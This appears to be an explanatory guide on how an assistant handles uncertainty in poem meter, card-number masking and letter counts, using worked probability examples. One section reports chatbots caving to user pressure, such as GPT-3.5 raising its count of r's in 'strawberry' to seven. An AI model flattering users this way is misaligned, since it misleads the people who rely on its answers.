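A user asks for a haiku about a cat that hates Mondays. Most people will enjoy the poem even if the second line has eight syllables, so suppose a poem is worth 1 with the right syllable count and 0.8 with the wrong one. A check that raises accuracy from 70% to 93% then adds 0.23 × 0.2 = 0.046 points, slightly less than the 0.05-point penalty for checking, so the assistant can write the poem without checking. A reasoning model that counts syllables quickly while drafting may as well do so, since the penalty is then smaller.

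A caveat about the limits of language models would spoil a joke about a cat more than an extra syllable would.

If the user makes the syllable count part of the request, the assistant should count each line, using a pronunciation dictionary if it has one, and point out words such as "fire" that could change the total. OpenAI's forest poem had to have exact line lengths, so a line with ten syllables doesn't meet the request. The same applies to a haiku for a competition that disqualifies entries with the wrong pattern.

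#### A sonnet's meter for a student

A student who asks an assistant to mark the stresses in a sonnet is likely to learn whatever it writes, because they aren't yet good at spotting mistakes. Errors are also likely. A model that marks each line correctly 90% of the time has only a 23% chance of getting all 14 lines right (0.9¹⁴), assuming its mistakes are independent. A single warning at the top would usually be true, but it wouldn't show the student which lines were wrong.

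The assistant should instead attach its doubts to particular words. Take the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 116, "Let me not to the marriage of true minds". A bad reply might read:

> This line is perfect iambic pentameter. Every second syllable is stressed: let ME not TO the MAR-riage OF true MINDS.

The syllable count and the name of the meter are right, but the reply forces the line into a regular pattern. Hardly anyone would read it aloud with a strong stress on "to" and "of". The student would learn that scansion means capitalizing every second syllable, and the confident tone gives no reason to question it. A better reply would be:

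> The line has ten syllables, and the poem's basic meter is iambic pentameter, which alternates weak and strong syllables. Shakespeare departs from that pattern here, and I'd read the line as LET me NOT to the MAR-riage of TRUE MINDS. A dictionary will confirm that "marriage" is stressed on its first syllable. The opening is less certain, because some readers stress "me" more than "let", and readers also differ on how strong "true" is. You could try both versions aloud, and if your class marks only the basic meter, you could ask your teacher how to treat lines like this one.

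This reply answers the student fully and separates what can be checked in a dictionary from what is a matter of judgment. It also states each doubt in ordinary words, as OpenAI recommends, next to the word it concerns.

The opposite mistake is to tell the student that language models can't hear sounds and that they should consult a textbook. That is honest about the model's input but doesn't help with the line. The model can get a good deal right about meter, and the student can check some of what it says by reading the line aloud.

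The assistant could decline part of the task. If it can't find a reading of line 9 that it would defend, it can mark the other 13 lines and leave that one for discussion. A blank is better than an invented pattern, because the student will know that the line still needs work.

#### Masking a card number without tools

Suppose a user pastes a customer's email into an assistant that has no code interpreter and asks for a copy that shows only the last four digits of a card number. A mistake could expose other digits to whoever receives the copy, so suppose also that an error is ten times as bad as in the original example.

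In the tests by Hou and colleagues, GPT-5 masked numbers correctly 98% of the time by reasoning. At that accuracy, with the high-stakes values, answering outright scores 0.38 and adding a flag scores 0.68, so the model should do the task and ask the user to review the result before sending it. GPT-4 was correct 59% of the time, and at that accuracy a flagged answer scores −3.57, so the model should decline.

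The assistant can also make the task easier by writing a row of asterisks and then copying only the last four digits. Copying all 16 digits and replacing 12 of them gives it many chances to miss one. It might still write the wrong number of asterisks, but that wouldn't expose any of the hidden digits.

A large batch is different. With 50 numbers and 98% accuracy on each, the chance of at least one mistake is 64%, and few people will inspect 50 lines carefully. Here the assistant should decline to do the masking by hand and give the user something that will do it exactly. In a spreadsheet with the numbers in column A, this formula works:

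```
="**** **** **** "&RIGHT(A2,4)
```

The assistant has solved the problem while declining the risky part of the job. The numbers have to be stored as text, because Excel keeps only 15 digits and would change the last digit of a 16-digit card number to 0.

Sometimes the output goes directly to another program, and no person reads it. OpenAI tells its models to return exactly the requested format in these cases, without surrounding text. This leaves no place for a written warning, which could even break the program. The developer should test that every output has the right form, for example 12 asterisks followed by four digits, and reject anything else. Better still, the developer can use ordinary code to mask the digits.

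### When the user objects

Chatbots have both resisted corrections and given in to them without basing their answers on the spelling. ChatGPT's voice mode kept insisting that "seventeen" has three e's, even after spelling it out, while GPT-3.5 let a user persuade it to raise its count of r's in "strawberry" from one to seven.

Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should acknowledge and correct a significant error, but it shouldn't change its position on a factual question solely to agree with the user. It still has to work out who is right.

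An objection is evidence, and how much it should change the assistant's confidence depends on how good the first answer was. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong counts and to 10% of right ones. If the assistant answered immediately with 70% accuracy, the chance that it was right after an objection is:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.28$$

So the assistant was probably wrong. If it had used a method that is right 99% of the time, the same calculation would give a 94% chance that it was right and the user had miscounted. In both cases, a recount takes a few seconds and is better than relying on the odds.

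The assistant should recount from scratch, writing out the letters before it mentions any total and using code if it can. Otherwise it may repeat its first number, which is already in the conversation, often with an explanation, or be swayed by the user's number. Writing the letters first also keeps the assistant from giving one number and then reversing it, which OpenAI treats as a minor fault in its examples.

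Suppose a user insists that "occasion" has two s's, after the assistant has answered one. The assistant writes:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | c | c | a | s | i | o | n |

The only s is the fifth letter. The assistant can now stick to its answer, since the user can check it against the row. It can also suggest that the disagreement may come from the common misspelling "occassion", which has two s's. If the user was asking about the word as it appears in a particular document, the assistant should count that spelling.

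If the recount shows that the user was right, a short correction is enough: "You're right, there are four. I missed the one near the end." The assistant shouldn't invent a reason for the mistake. A model's account of how it reached an answer is unreliable, so an explanation about tokens may be no more accurate than the first count.

When an assistant corrects a count, it should also correct anything that depended on it. If the customer with the shop sign has already received a price for five E's, the assistant has to update the price too.

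A user and an assistant can disagree about how a word sounds and both be right. A user who objects that "fire" has two syllables is describing a real pronunciation, so the assistant can accept it without withdrawing its one-syllable count. It should then recount the line using the user's pronunciation. But it shouldn't agree that "cabin" has one syllable, because no standard accent supports that. A dictionary can help distinguish a real variant from a mistake, although an entry with only one pronunciation doesn't prove that the user's is wrong.

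Some users will keep objecting after they have seen the letters. In an OpenAI example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the assistant restates the scientific consensus and adds that it isn't there to persuade anyone. In a dispute over spelling, the assistant can likewise leave the numbered letters on the screen, say that it still counts one s, and go on with whatever the user needs next.

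In a voice conversation, the user can't see the letters listed. The assistant can read them out with their numbers, but the list is hard to follow by ear, and the voice model may be weaker than the one behind the text chat. If the voice model can pass questions to a stronger one, it would be sensible to do so when the user disputes a letter count, because this takes one extra request and the first answer is then more likely than usual to be wrong.
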